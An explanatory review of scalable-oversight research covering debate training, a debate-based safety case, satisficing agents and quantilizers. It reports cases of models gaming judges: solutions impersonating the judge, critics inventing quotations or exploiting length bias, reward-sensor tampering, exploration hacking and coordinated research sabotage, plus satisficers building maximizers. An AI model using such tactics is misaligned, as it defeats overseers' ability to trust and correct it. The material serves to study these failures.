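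*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) tested whether judges become more accurate as debaters become more skilled. The researchers used a version of DPO to train models to debate questions about short stories. The judge could read only the passages the debaters quoted. The researchers measured a model's skill by its win rate against other versions from the same training run. According to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, debate was the only method they tested in which the judge's accuracy rose significantly with the debater's skill. Earlier work had compared debate with consultancy, in which a single agent argues for one answer, but the judge in that work believed the consultant about 90% of the time. The new study used a better-calibrated judge, which makes the comparison fairer.

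More recent trials with human judges are also encouraging. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19, and their accuracy rose by 6.9% after a debate and fell by 1.3% after consultancy. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) recorded what judges believed beforehand, so that prior knowledge would not count as a benefit of debate. Human accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy on related topics also rose, from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the p-value was 1.0, so this is not evidence that the benefit carries over. AI judges had mixed results. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%, although Claude's drop could be due to chance.

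### Training against a critic

Kenton and colleagues measured how accurately a trained model answered competition-style mathematics problems. One model learns to play both Alice, who writes a solution, and Bob, who writes a critique. A smaller, fixed model votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's is the rest. The researchers used the true answers only to measure results, except in a comparison run that rewarded correct answers directly.

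| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution | 72.6% |
| Judge reads the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| Comparison with the true answer | 77.3% |

The critic closed 45% of the gap between the weak judge and the true answers, but its effect after accuracy peaked matters more. Without a critic, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising, the same overoptimization that Gao and colleagues measured. Alice learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or Bob, and did so in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete. With a critic, these tricks did not become dominant and accuracy stayed near its peak. This stability is useful where nobody has the true answers, because a developer could not tell when to stop training.

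The same team also tried a contest between outputs, in which the judge compared two solutions without a critique. This led to reward hacking even faster than judging solutions one at a time, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. This result is the most direct evidence so far that the benefit comes from criticism and not from competition alone, although it covers only one type of task and one judge.

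Bob can exploit the judge too. In early runs he won almost every debate with long critiques, because the judge favoured length. Limiting critiques to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues think that, without such restrictions, debate training would probably teach models to exploit the judge. When they weakened the judge by removing its written reasoning, Bob invented quotations from Alice's solutions and the judge often believed him. When Alice was allowed to reply, her accuracy returned almost to what it had been with the stronger judge and no reply.

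They contrast their results with concurrent work by Wells and colleagues (2026), whose critic increasingly won with false objections while the accuracy of the solutions rose. Both can happen if false objections harm correct and incorrect solutions about equally, because a correct solution then keeps its advantage. However, the judge's verdicts become useless for telling whether training is working.

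It is less clear that the critic has to improve along with the policy. In 2026 the research group Arcadia Alignment used selection to imitate training on 28 coding, puzzle and formal-proof questions. The group sampled 50 solutions per question and 50 critiques per solution, then selected solutions that the judge still favoured after reading the critiques. On coding problems, selecting for the judge's approval alone made solutions less accurate, and adding a critic removed this effect. Selecting the most damaging critiques instead of typical ones made no significant difference. However, Kenton and colleagues found that critics not trained alongside Alice were no better than no critic. Choosing among 20 solutions applies much less pressure than a full training run, in which Alice has time to learn what a fixed critic overlooks.

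*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that, without training, debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. It also cites a 2025 comparison of four oversight games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given skill gap, but in every game the success rate fell as the system under oversight became stronger.

Mathematics and code have answers that a program can check. Nobody has yet shown that debate training has the same benefit for research plans or value judgements, where a persuasive false objection may be much harder to reject.

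### An error rate low enough for the job

Debate training rewards winning, but a developer who wants to use the resulting system needs to know how often it is wrong. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection, and the main danger considered is that it sabotages research by producing false results.

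The case rests on four claims. Training has brought the agent close to the best possible play, and an agent that plays this well makes mistakes at most a small fraction of the time. Continued training during use keeps the error rate below a limit ε, and the agent cannot cause unacceptable harm at that rate. The agent does not have to be the best debater available, so the contest in training is a way to meet a fixed standard in use.

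The limit depends on how many bad actions serious sabotage would take. Suppose it takes ten, and the agent performs a thousand actions before the developers reset the data centre. With independent errors at a rate of 1%, more than half of runs would contain ten or more. At a rate of 0.1%, only about one run in ten million would. But a deceptive agent's errors need not be independent. Over a hundred runs, an average of 0.1% also allows 99 perfect runs and one with a hundred bad actions. Buhl and colleagues therefore require that the agent cannot coordinate across runs, and acknowledge that copies of the same model might do so without communicating.

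Buhl and colleagues add a second threshold for the finished research paper, which must pass every one of several debates about whether it is true. If a false paper has a 10% chance of passing each debate independently, only one in 100,000 will pass five. But a paper that exploits a consistent weakness in the judge could pass all five as easily as one. Systematic errors in human judgement are therefore the main worry, and they expect good human input to be among the hardest parts of the case to secure.

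Prover-estimator debate offers a similar test for training. If Alice cannot find stable arguments that she can support, her average reward should fall below a known level, so a developer can accept or reject the trained system by its reward. The test works only if the agent is trying to win. An agent could instead deliberately avoid strategies that training would reinforce, which researchers call exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet has a reliable way to rule this out, and they do not think current techniques can support a strong case.

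*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes alignment safety cases in general for justifying a system after it has been developed, whereas the established practice in safety engineering is to look for hazards throughout a system's life. The debate sketch partly addresses this by continuing to train and check the agent during use. This protection works only if each individual error is tolerable, because retraining can correct a mistake only after it happens. If a single wrong action could cause a catastrophe, both the claim about continued training and the claim about tolerable errors fail.

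## Satisficing agents and their instability

The safety case for debate applies a threshold to an agent trained to win, whereas a satisficing agent uses a threshold to choose its own actions. A satisficing agent should therefore stop once it has done enough and avoid the extreme actions that strong optimization of an imperfect score tends to produce. Whether it does depends on what has to reach the threshold and how the agent chooses among the actions that pass.

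### Enough on average, or almost certainly enough

A utility function U gives every outcome a number. The expected utility of an action is the average of U over its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A maximizer takes the action with the highest expected utility, whereas a satisficer with level t may take any action a for which

E[U | a] ≥ t.

A capped maximizer resembles a satisficer, but it maximizes E[min(U, t)], which ignores any utility above t. *Quantifying Bounded Rationality* (2025) formalizes Simon's aspiration level in a related way, assigning a utility of 1 to outcomes above the level and 0 to all others. An agent that maximizes the expected value of this function maximizes its chance of exceeding the level.

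*Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011) illustrates the difference between a satisficer and a capped maximizer with an agent that makes paperclips. Its utility is the number of paperclips, and as a satisficer it aims for an expected utility of at least 9. A 90% chance of having made ten paperclips gives an expected utility of 9, so the satisficer can stop. A maximizer whose utility is capped at 9 gets only 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 in the same situation, and can still gain by becoming more certain that it has made the paperclips.

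| Plan | Expected paperclips | Satisficer | Expected paperclips, capped at 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% chance of ten | 9 | Accepts | 8.1 |
| 99.9999% chance of nine | 8.999991 | Rejects | 8.999991 |
| 99.99999% chance of a trillion | About a trillion | Accepts | 8.9999991 |
| One chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of 10¹⁰¹ | 10 | Accepts | Almost 0 |

The satisficer judges plans only by the average number of paperclips they would make, so it rejects a plan that would almost certainly make nine and accepts a gamble that would almost certainly fail. The capped maximizer avoids the gamble, but of these four plans it prefers the one that makes a trillion paperclips, because that plan is very slightly more certain to make at least nine. It could also spend unlimited resources recounting and guarding the paperclips it has. A penalty for making too many doesn't remove this incentive, since an agent whose goal is exactly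 nine can always build better ways of checking that there are nine.

### Why a satisficer might become a maximizer

Armstrong's argument concerns agents that can rewrite themselves or build other agents. Suppose a satisficer has a plan that reaches its target level of utility. A maximizer of the same utility function could carry out that plan or find a better one, so the satisficer can also reach its target by creating such a maximizer. If the plan is complicated and self-modification is simple, becoming a maximizer is easier. Armstrong concludes that satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers unless designers can forbid every way of becoming or creating a maximizer.

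The argument shows only that a satisficer may become a maximizer. Stopping at a 90% chance of ten paperclips is just as acceptable to it. Simon's satisficer takes the first acceptable option it finds, so the outcome depends on whether its search reaches self-modification before another acceptable option. Armstrong also sets aside cases where others penalize maximizers. These cases could be important because an agent that tries to seize every resource will provoke opposition that a modest one would avoid.

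Armstrong added to his post a reader's example of a satisficer who has to become a maximizer to reach the expected utility she needs. Sally needs an expected utility of 9 and enters a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and she gets 10 if she refuses. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so her expected utility before the toss is (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is too low. As a maximizer she would refuse, so her expected utility would be (8 + 10)/2 = 9.

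Sally's problem comes from choosing one step at a time. If she could commit to a complete plan before the toss, she would plan to refuse the 9 and would not need to rewrite herself. She would act as a maximizer in this game, but in games where several plans reached her level, she could still choose any of them.

Neither version of the argument applies to a capped maximizer. It values 10 paperclips no more than 9, so if Sally were one, her expected utility would be 8.5 whatever she did. It may even have a reason to avoid becoming an uncapped maximizer, which would give up 20 certain paperclips for a 90% chance of an astronomical number. That trade would reduce expected capped utility from 9 to 8.1. But this is little reassurance, because it is already a maximizer and has its own reasons for going to extremes.

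Preventing a satisficer from modifying itself would not be enough either. It could build a separate maximizer to gather resources, and the maximizer could carry on after the satisficer stopped.

### Too many acceptable actions

In 2015 Armstrong made a broader objection, that a satisficer's behaviour is undefined. The definition doesn't require the agent to do only the minimum needed to reach its level, though people imagine that it will. Suppose the agent can reach its level by pressing a button that makes one paperclip. It could just press the button, but before pressing it, it could also turn itself into a maximizer of almost anything or send out a second agent to turn the universe into cream cheese. All these plans reach the level, so designers who want minimal effort have to specify it separately.

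The same gap appears in the invented case with four kinds of output. Suppose a satisficer can produce any output and requires a proxy score of at least 5.

| How it chooses among passing outputs | Average true value |
|---|---|
| Lowest passing score | 5 |
| Drawn from the reference policy until one passes | 4.44 |
| Evenly among the three kinds that pass | −12.3 |
| Highest score | −50 |

The threshold is the same in all four rows, so the difference comes entirely from a choice that the definition of a satisficer leaves open. Giving every acceptable plan an equal chance may be especially risky for an agent that acts in the world. A plan that gathers resources or keeps many options open can continue in many ways, and each counts as another plan, so such plans could make up most of the acceptable ones.

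### An upper limit as well as a lower one

A satisficer can become a maximizer because raising expected utility never turns an acceptable action into an unacceptable one. Armstrong (2017), in *Not all non maximisers become maximisers*, adds an upper limit, so that a doubly bounded satisficer has to keep its expected utility between q and r. Turning itself into an ordinary maximizer would usually raise its expected utility above r.

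This agent can behave in ways that no maximizer would. A sequel, *Agents that don't become maximisers* (2017), gives an example with three actions, whose utilities are 0, 5 and 10. One action is removed at random and the agent picks one of the other two. Its expected utility before the removal must lie between 4 and 6. It can meet this requirement by choosing 0 over 5, 5 over 10, and 10 over 0, for an average of 5. These choices form a cycle, as the preferences of divided judges can. No consistent ranking of the three actions meets the requirement. For example, always taking the higher utility gives an average of 8.3, and preferring 5, then 10, then 0 gives 6.7.

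The agent is not stable either. If the utilities are 0, 4 and 11, the option worth 11 might be removed, leaving only 0 and 4, neither of which is in the range. Before the removal, the agent therefore has a reason to rewrite itself to follow the cycle whatever happens. It may also have a reason to avoid information. For example, an agent that needs its estimate of some probability to stay between 0.4 and 0.6 should not watch a video that would settle the question.

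A more serious weakness, which Armstrong points out, is that the agent can mix an extreme policy with a useless one. In the invented case, a policy that produces the exploit 37.5% of the time and a poor output otherwise has an average proxy score of exactly 5 but an average true value of −17.5. An upper limit on the average proxy score excludes the pure maximizer but still allows a policy that randomly chooses the same action some of the time.

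### Passing an aspiration from step to step

SatisfIA, a volunteer project led by Jobst Heitzig, develops agents that aim for a target instead of a maximum. Each agent tries to make the expected total of some quantity equal a chosen value, called its aspiration, or fall within a chosen range. Many policies usually achieve this, so the designers can use the choice among them to make the agent safer.

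The basic algorithm needs a model of the environment that gives the probability of each result of each action. The agent first uses this model to compute the lowest and highest expected totals it could still obtain from each state and after each possible action. An aspiration is feasible if it lies between these two totals.

Suppose the agent is in a state with a feasible aspiration E. For each action it finds the feasible aspiration closest to E. It then picks one action whose aspiration E₋ is no higher than E and another whose aspiration E₊ is no lower. It takes the higher one with probability

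p = (E − E₋) / (E₊ − E₋),

or simply takes either action if both aspirations equal E. The agent also has to pass the aspiration on to the next state. If the chosen action's aspiration lies a quarter of the way up that action's feasible range, the new aspiration lies a quarter of the way up the new state's range.

*Aspiration based designs 2* (2024) uses a shopping trip as an example. An agent at home wants 2.5 apples on average. At the market it can buy one or two packs of three apples. Walking always succeeds, so its feasible range is 3 to 6 apples on average. Public transport arrives in time with probability 2/3, so its range is 2 to 4. Staying at home gives 0.

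If the agent considers staying at home and walking, the aspiration is 0 for staying at home and 3 for walking. It walks with probability 2.5/3 = 5/6 and, if it walks, buys one pack, so the average is 5/6 × 3 = 2.5.

If the agent considers public transport instead, an aspiration of 2.5 is already feasible, so it takes the bus. Because 2.5 lies a quarter of the way from 2 to 4, the new aspiration at the market lies a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, at 3.75. The agent buys two packs with probability 1/4 and one pack otherwise. Since it reaches the market two thirds of the time, the average is again 2/3 × 3.75 = 2.5.

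The researchers prove that this works for any feasible aspiration if the agent's model is correct, but the guarantee covers only the average outcome. The agent that takes the bus gets no apples a third of the time, three apples half the time and six apples a sixth of the time.

The guarantee doesn't make the agent safe either, because the agent can also achieve the right average by maximizing with some probability and minimizing otherwise. SatisfIA gives the example of an agent asked to restore the global mean temperature to its pre-industrial level, which could meet the target on average by randomizing between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. The design's safety therefore depends on how the agent selects its candidate actions.

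### Using the remaining freedom

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) extends the method to several quantities at once. The user specifies a target set of acceptable combinations, such as a total of ten apples and oranges at no more than one euro each. The agent never adds the quantities into a single score. With two quantities, it finds three reference policies whose expected totals form a triangle that overlaps the target set. At each step it shifts the target set, and shrinks it if necessary, to fit what is still feasible.

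One proposed safety criterion measures how unpredictable the agent could make its surroundings if it malfunctioned or tried to cause disorder. Another is the KL divergence from a default policy, perhaps learned by watching people do similar tasks. Dima and colleagues recommend using such criteria to make some actions more likely, rather than always taking the action that scores best, because a safety measure can be an imperfect proxy too.

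Simple criteria can fail even in small problems. SatisfIA considers an agent that has a week to collect fourteen apples and can harvest at most six a day. A criterion that favours aspirations near the middle of the feasible range makes the agent harvest six apples on each of the first two days. A similar criterion that favours moderate daily amounts makes it do nothing for four days and harvest the maximum on the last two. Both criteria look only one step ahead, so the project turned to measures that take later actions into account.

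The design addresses part of Armstrong's case against satisficers. An aspiration below the maximum excludes plain maximization, and the safety criteria guide the choice among acceptable actions. But these criteria have to exclude mixtures of extreme policies, and Dima and colleagues propose them without testing whether they prevent harm. The agent might also cause another agent to maximize, which is outside SatisfIA's scope. The project also assumes that designers write the decision rule by hand, which rules out an agent that consists of a single trained network.

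### Learning to hit a target

Heitzig and a student first tried to build satisficing agents with Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates the future reward from each action. In the simplest version, the agent had a fixed setting, λ, between 0 and 1. At 0 it always chose the lowest-valued action, and at 1 it always chose the highest. Average reward rose in proportion to λ on a repeated slot-machine problem, but seemed to rise with the square of λ in a boat-racing game. Because the relationship differed between tasks, a developer could not tell in advance which λ would achieve a given target.

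They then gave the agent a target to pass from step to step. Early in training, its estimates of future reward were too low, so it chose maximizing actions and overshot the target. Later it learned to avoid reward towards the end of each episode to bring the total down. Subtracting each reward from the target gave more stable results, even though it can leave the agent with a target it cannot reach. With a million training steps and separately learned upper and lower bounds, the original method did as well as subtraction on the slot-machine and boat-racing tasks. Both methods did poorly on a simple navigation task.

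This difficulty applies to thresholds in general. An agent that aims for a particular total needs accurate estimates, whereas a maximizer only has to rank the best action first and can succeed even if all its estimates are too low. SatisfIA switched to planning with a known model after these problems, although Dima and colleagues report preliminary experiments suggesting that learning can work for a single quantity.

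### When the level moves

A satisficer also needs a level that it can reach. Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, study an agent that chooses repeatedly among options with unknown rewards. It picks the option with the highest value of

(share of past trials) × (average reward so far − level).

When an option exceeds the level, this rule favours options the agent has tried often. When every option falls short, it favours those the agent has tried least, so the agent keeps exploring. Suppose two options succeed 60% and 40% of the time. With a level of 0.5, only the better option is acceptable, so satisficing leads to the same choice as maximizing. With a level of 0.7, both fall short, by 0.1 and 0.3, and in the long run the agent keeps choosing the worse option a quarter of the time. In simulations, Shinriki and colleagues reduced such losses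 by adjusting the level to the evidence.

The German economist Reinhard Selten developed a theory of how a decision maker with several goals that cannot be combined into one score adjusts the minimum level it will accept for each. If no option meets every level, the decision maker lowers the level of one designated goal by a step. If some option does, it raises the level of the most urgent goal whose level can still go up. The process ends when no level can be raised, and the decision maker can then choose any option that meets them all. *Resolving Multi-Goal Trade-Offs in Single-Pass Decision Models* (Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues, 2026) applies this theory to an AI model that approves or rejects actions proposed by software agents.

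Lowering levels can eventually make a disastrous option acceptable. Hegelich and colleagues therefore add a fixed minimum for each goal, and their model refuses every option if none meets all the minimums. In their security tests, it refused all 80 sets in which every option was harmful, but so did a simpler model with an added "refuse" option and no levels. The minimums mattered more when they changed between otherwise identical cases. In one set of tests, their model handled 50% of these changes correctly, compared with 25% for a model that read the same minimums in its prompt. Their model scored higher overall than the prompted model on that set (83.0% against 78.1%) but lower on another (81.5% against 85.5%). It also refused 29% of the time when a safe option was available.

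Selten's rule for raising levels brings back the problem that satisficing was supposed to avoid. With one goal and a fixed set of options, the level rises until only the best option remains. In the invented case, it would rise from 5 to 10 and leave only the exploit. A separate minimum for harmlessness could prevent this, but only if the system could recognize the exploit as harmful.

### Declining a free improvement

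Philosophers have debated whether it can be rational to settle for less than the best when getting the best would require no extra sacrifice. Michael Slote argued in 1984 that it can, and he said in his Tanner Lectures that self-interested rationality doesn't require people to do the best they can for themselves. In one of his examples, a person who has had enough to eat declines a snack they would still enjoy. Slote thinks this can be reasonable even if the snack is free and would do no harm.

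Philip Pettit objected that a satisficer who turns down a better option has a reason to take it and no reason to refuse it, so refusing is irrational. The objection applies when both options are available and the chooser knows which is better. It doesn't apply to Simon's house seller, who might lose the present offer by waiting for a higher one. Most philosophers have sided against Slote on the related moral question. Slater (2019) writes in *Satisficing consequentialism still doesn't satisfy* that the moral version of satisficing has been widely rejected for more than twenty years because it permits people to do less good for no reason. Some of its defenders now base it on limits to the effort that morality can demand of people, but that defense gives little reason to build a satisficing machine.

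Pettit's objection has the same structure as Armstrong's argument. The definition of a satisficer allows it to stop at t, but if it values U and can increase U without sacrificing anything, its values give it no reason to stop there or to remain the kind of agent that does.

Pettit's argument seems to fail when utility estimates are unreliable, because an option with a higher estimate may be far worse, like the exploit in the invented case. A designer who knows that very high scores are often wrong has a good reason to settle for a lower one.

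But a defender of maximization can reply that the agent should correct its estimates for this unreliability and then maximize the corrected estimates. If the correction is right, the exploit no longer looks better, and Pettit's objection applies again to any remaining improvements. Distrust therefore justifies satisficing only when designers know that high estimates are unreliable but cannot say by how much. Designers who use a learned reward model are often in this position.

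A designer may want an agent to stop at a good-enough score because the proxy might be wrong. An agent that treats the proxy as its own utility does not share this doubt, so it would still accept a maximizer of that proxy as a successor. An agent that did share the doubt would have a reason not to build one. It would still have to choose among the actions that reach its target score, some of which may do so only because the proxy is wrong about them. Quantilization makes that choice by drawing at random from actions that a trusted base distribution already makes likely.

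## Quantilizers and the bound on expected harm

Jessica Taylor introduced the quantilizer in *Quantilizers* (2016), written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. MIRI's announcement, *New paper*, calls quantilizing a formal version of satisficing. A quantilizer picks an action at random from the top-scoring share of ordinary behaviour. Its designers set the size of that share, whereas a satisficer's designers set the score an action must reach.

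### How a quantilizer chooses

A q-quantilizer needs a base distribution γ over actions, a proxy score, and a fraction q between 0 and 1. The agent ranks the actions by score and works down from the top, adding up their base probabilities until the total reaches q. If the last action would take the total past q, the agent keeps only enough of its probability to reach q. The agent then divides each kept probability by q, so that they add up to one, and samples an action from the resulting distribution.

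With q = 1, the agent imitates the base distribution. As q approaches zero, it approaches a maximizer that can choose only among actions that have nonzero probability under the base distribution. A developer can approximate a 0.1-quantilizer by drawing 1,000 actions from the base distribution, scoring them all and picking one of the 100 highest-scoring at random. Best-of-N is similar but always picks the highest-scoring action.

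In the invented case with four kinds of output, with the reference policy as the base distribution, quantilizing gives these results.

| q | Poor | Acceptable | Excellent | Exploit | Average proxy score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 40% | 9% | 1% | 3.82 | 3.22 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 80% | 18% | 2% | 5.64 | 4.44 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 90% | 10% | 8.20 | 2.20 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 80% | 20% | 8.40 | −3.60 |
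| 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 10.00 | −50.00 |

### The bound and its proof

Write P(a) for the probability that the quantilizer takes action a. The agent either drops an action or divides at most its whole base probability by q, so for every action

P(a) ≤ γ(a)/q.

Now let h(a) be any harm that action a might do, where h is never negative. Multiplying both sides by h(a) and adding up over all actions gives

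expected harm under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm under the base distribution.

A 0.1-quantilizer therefore has at most 10 times the expected harm of the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. The designers don't have to measure the harm or even know what it is, because the inequality holds for every harm function h.

In the invented case, the harm is the amount by which the proxy overstates true value, which is 60 points for an exploit and zero for everything else. The harm averages 0.6 under the reference policy, 1.2 at q = 0.5, and 6 at q = 0.1. The last two figures are the maximum the bound allows, because the exploit has the highest score and all of its base probability therefore falls within the top q fraction.

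This protection is stronger than a limit on KL divergence. In the earlier example of heavy-tailed scores, a score above a million had a base probability of one in 10¹⁸. A policy could raise that to one in 100,000, making such scores ten trillion times as likely, with almost no increase in its KL divergence. A 0.1-quantilizer can make them at most ten times as likely.

### Why no other rule has a better guarantee

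Taylor also proved that a quantilizer gets the highest average score of any policy that keeps this bound for every possible harm. If a policy makes one action more than 1/q times as likely as the base distribution does, and all the harm comes from that action, then the policy's expected harm is more than 1/q times the base level. To keep the bound, a policy must therefore give each action a probability of at most γ(a)/q. A quantilizer gets the highest average score within these limits by giving the best action as much probability as allowed, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to one.

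The proof assumes the worst about where the harm lies, so a designer who knows something about the errors can do better. If the designer in the invented case knew that scores near 10 were suspicious, the agent could discard the top 1% of the distribution and draw from the next 9%, for a true value of 8. The theorem alone doesn't justify this, because under its assumptions a high score is no more suspicious than a low one.

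Even so, the limit helps when the proxy's errors are among the highest-scoring outputs. In the invented case, a quantilizer with q of about 0.13 has an average proxy score of 7.48 and a true value of 2.8, and 7.8% of its outputs are exploits. At the same average proxy score, the policy trained to beat a fixed opponent has a true value of 0.49, and the policy that maximizes the score under a KL penalty has a true value of −6.1.

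### When a bounded risk is still a bad trade

All the same, 2.8 is less than the 3.22 that the reference policy achieves with no optimization. The bound limits how much harm can grow, but the quantilizer can still lose more through harm than it gains in score. If k is the average amount by which the proxy overstates true value under the base distribution, the guaranteed true value is

average proxy score of the quantilizer − k/q.

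When q shrinks tenfold, the second term grows tenfold, while the first usually grows much more slowly. If proxy scores follow a normal distribution, the average score of the top fraction q is 1.76 standard deviations above the mean at q = 0.1, 2.67 at q = 0.01 and 3.37 at q = 0.001. Each of these tenfold increases in possible harm therefore raises the average score by less than one standard deviation.

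In the invented case, the best choice is q = 0.5, and any q below about 0.16 is worse than using the reference policy unchanged. Marklund and colleagues found the same pattern with a KL penalty, where moderate pressure works better than either extreme.

To find the best q, however, the designer needs a good estimate of k. The true k here is 0.6, but a designer who estimated it at 0.3 would calculate that q = 0.1 was better than q = 0.5 and do worse than the reference policy. Underestimates are likely because all of the error comes from one output in a hundred. Someone who checked 50 outputs from the reference policy would see no exploit about 60% of the time. They would then take k to be zero and have no reason to choose anything but the highest-scoring output.

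The absolute level of harm matters too. If ordinary behaviour causes a disaster once in a million actions, a 0.01-quantilizer might cause one every 10,000 actions. That could be tolerable for an agent that acts once a week, but an agent that acts 10,000 times a day would average a disaster a day.

### What the score leaves out

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, asks what happens if the proxy can also miss benefits. True value is the sum of an explicit part U, which the agent is told, and a hidden part I. The agent also has demonstrations of people doing the task, and I averages at least −k across them. This assumes that a good teacher who leaves something out of the instructions will still show it in practice. The strategy with the best guarantee depends on the limits on I.

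| Limit on the hidden part | Best guarantee | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|
| Never above c | Quantilizing | Quantilizer's average U − k/q − c(1 − q)/q |
| Never below −c | Full optimization or imitation, whichever gives more | Highest U − c, or demonstrators' average U − k |
| None | Imitation | Demonstrators' average U − k |

The first row follows from the bound on harm. If the hidden part I never exceeds c, then c − I is never negative, so the bound applies with c − I as the harm. Its average is at most c + k in the demonstrations, and therefore at most (c + k)/q under the quantilizer. In Taylor's original setting c is zero, so the proxy never understates an action's value.

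If the hidden part has a floor but no ceiling, quantilizing loses its advantage, because the actions it discards may hide large benefits that offset large harms in the actions it keeps. In the invented case, suppose designers know only that the hidden part averages −0.6 and is never below −60. Each poor output might then hide a benefit of 58.8 and each other output a loss of 60, and the average would still be −0.6. A 0.5-quantilizer drops every poor output, so it would get 5.64 − 60 = −54.4. Full optimization guarantees at least 10 − 60 = −50, and imitation guarantees 3.22. If hidden losses could never exceed 5 points, full optimization would guarantee at least 5 and be the best choice.

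If hidden losses and benefits can be arbitrarily large, any departure from the demonstrations could be arbitrarily bad. The departure makes some action more common and another less common, and the first could carry a huge hidden loss that, in the demonstrations, was offset by a huge hidden benefit from the second.

Carey also points out a weakness in methods that add an imitation term to the score and then choose the single action with the highest total. If actions vary continuously, as steering angles do, the base distribution gives any exact action a probability of zero. There is therefore no limit on how large the losses can be for a policy that always takes one exact action, however much weight it puts on imitation.

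There is no obvious limit to the hidden harm a powerful agent can do, so the case for quantilizing depends on whether hidden benefits are limited. Such a limit is plausible for a narrow task with a well-understood purpose, where people rarely do great good that the score misses. It is much less plausible for an agent that runs a company or advises a government.

### Tests against imitation

Carey built three test environments in which the agent receives a misleading reward.

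| Environment | Human demonstrations | Reward the agent sees | True performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | How far right the car is | Reaching the finish quickly |
| Hopper | 3,835 | How far the robot leans forward | Staying up and moving forward |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Game score minus a penalty for trapping the ball |

Each quantilizer was a neural network that learned to imitate the top-scoring fraction q of the demonstrations, with q as low as 0.01. Carey compared these networks with one that imitated all the demonstrations and with a reinforcement learning agent that maximized the visible reward.

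The maximizers exploited the reward every time. The car stayed on the right-hand hill without going to the finish, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it bounced indefinitely. The quantilizers had better true performance than the maximizers in all three environments.

The quantilizers did less well against plain imitation than against the maximizers. In Hopper, the 0.01-quantilizer was substantially better than the imitator, but quantilizers with a larger q were not. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers were somewhat worse than the imitator. Carey writes in the abstract that quantilizing outperforms the baselines on these tasks. It did outperform the maximizers, but it outperformed imitation only in Hopper.

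The pattern also does not fit the theory. Quantilizing has a guarantee only in Video Pinball, where the hidden part of the reward has a ceiling because trapping the ball can only lower true performance. A likely reason is that the networks were not true quantilizers. The theorems assume that the agent knows the base distribution and samples from it exactly, whereas these agents learned to copy a limited number of examples imperfectly. The top 1% is about 38 demonstrations in Hopper, 9 in Mountain Car and 4 in Video Pinball. In Video Pinball, even the visible reward showed no clear trend as q fell, so selecting better demonstrations did not reliably produce a better-scoring player. The tests support quantilizing over maximizing a bad reward, but give little reason to prefer it to imitation.

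### Corrupted rewards

A reward can also be wrong because the agent's sensor fails or because the agent has tampered with it. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a household robot that discovers it can get the maximum reward reading by standing in the shower, which short-circuits its reward sensor. The paper proves that if any state's reward could be wrong in any way, every agent's worst-case loss is at least half the greatest possible loss. The robot then has no way to tell whether its reading for the shower or its reading for baking a cake is false.

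They therefore assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that at most a small fraction ε of states have false readings, and that high rewards are common, meaning that for any level δ, at most a fraction δ of states have a true reward below δ. They also assume that the agent can stay in any state. Their quantilizing agent first visits every state, then picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ and stays there.

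At least a fraction 1 − δ of all states pass this test. In the worst case, every corrupt state passes and is really worth nothing, so the chance of picking one is at most ε/(1 − δ). The average true reward is then at least

δ × (1 − ε/(1 − δ)).

This is largest when δ = 1 − √ε, where it equals (1 − √ε)². If one state in a thousand is corrupt, δ is 0.968 and the agent loses at most about 6% of the best possible reward. Under the same assumptions, an agent that maximizes observed reward can lose nearly all of it.

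The result depends on corrupt states being worth at least zero. At this threshold, the agent may pick a corrupt state about 3% of the time. If such a state were worth −50, like the exploit, the agent's average true reward could be as low as −0.6.

Choosing actions with some randomness isn't enough to keep an agent out of corrupt states. Suppose one action leads to an honest state worth slightly less than 1, and 99 others lead to a corrupt state with a reading of 1. An agent that usually takes the highest-valued action and sometimes a random one will end up in the corrupt state almost all the time. A quantilizer that picks at random between the two states will choose the honest one half the time. Picking at random among high-scoring policies can also fail, since many of them may get their reward from the same corrupt state.

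Everitt and colleagues tested the agent on a small grid with one corrupt tile, which had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. The grid also had one, two or four goal tiles worth 0.9, and the other tiles were worth 0.1. The table compares the agent's average true reward over 100 runs with that of two Q-learning agents.

| Agent | One goal tile | Two goal tiles | Four goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
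| Q-learning | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Softmax Q-learning (more random) | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Quantilizer, δ = 0.2 | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantilizer, δ = 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
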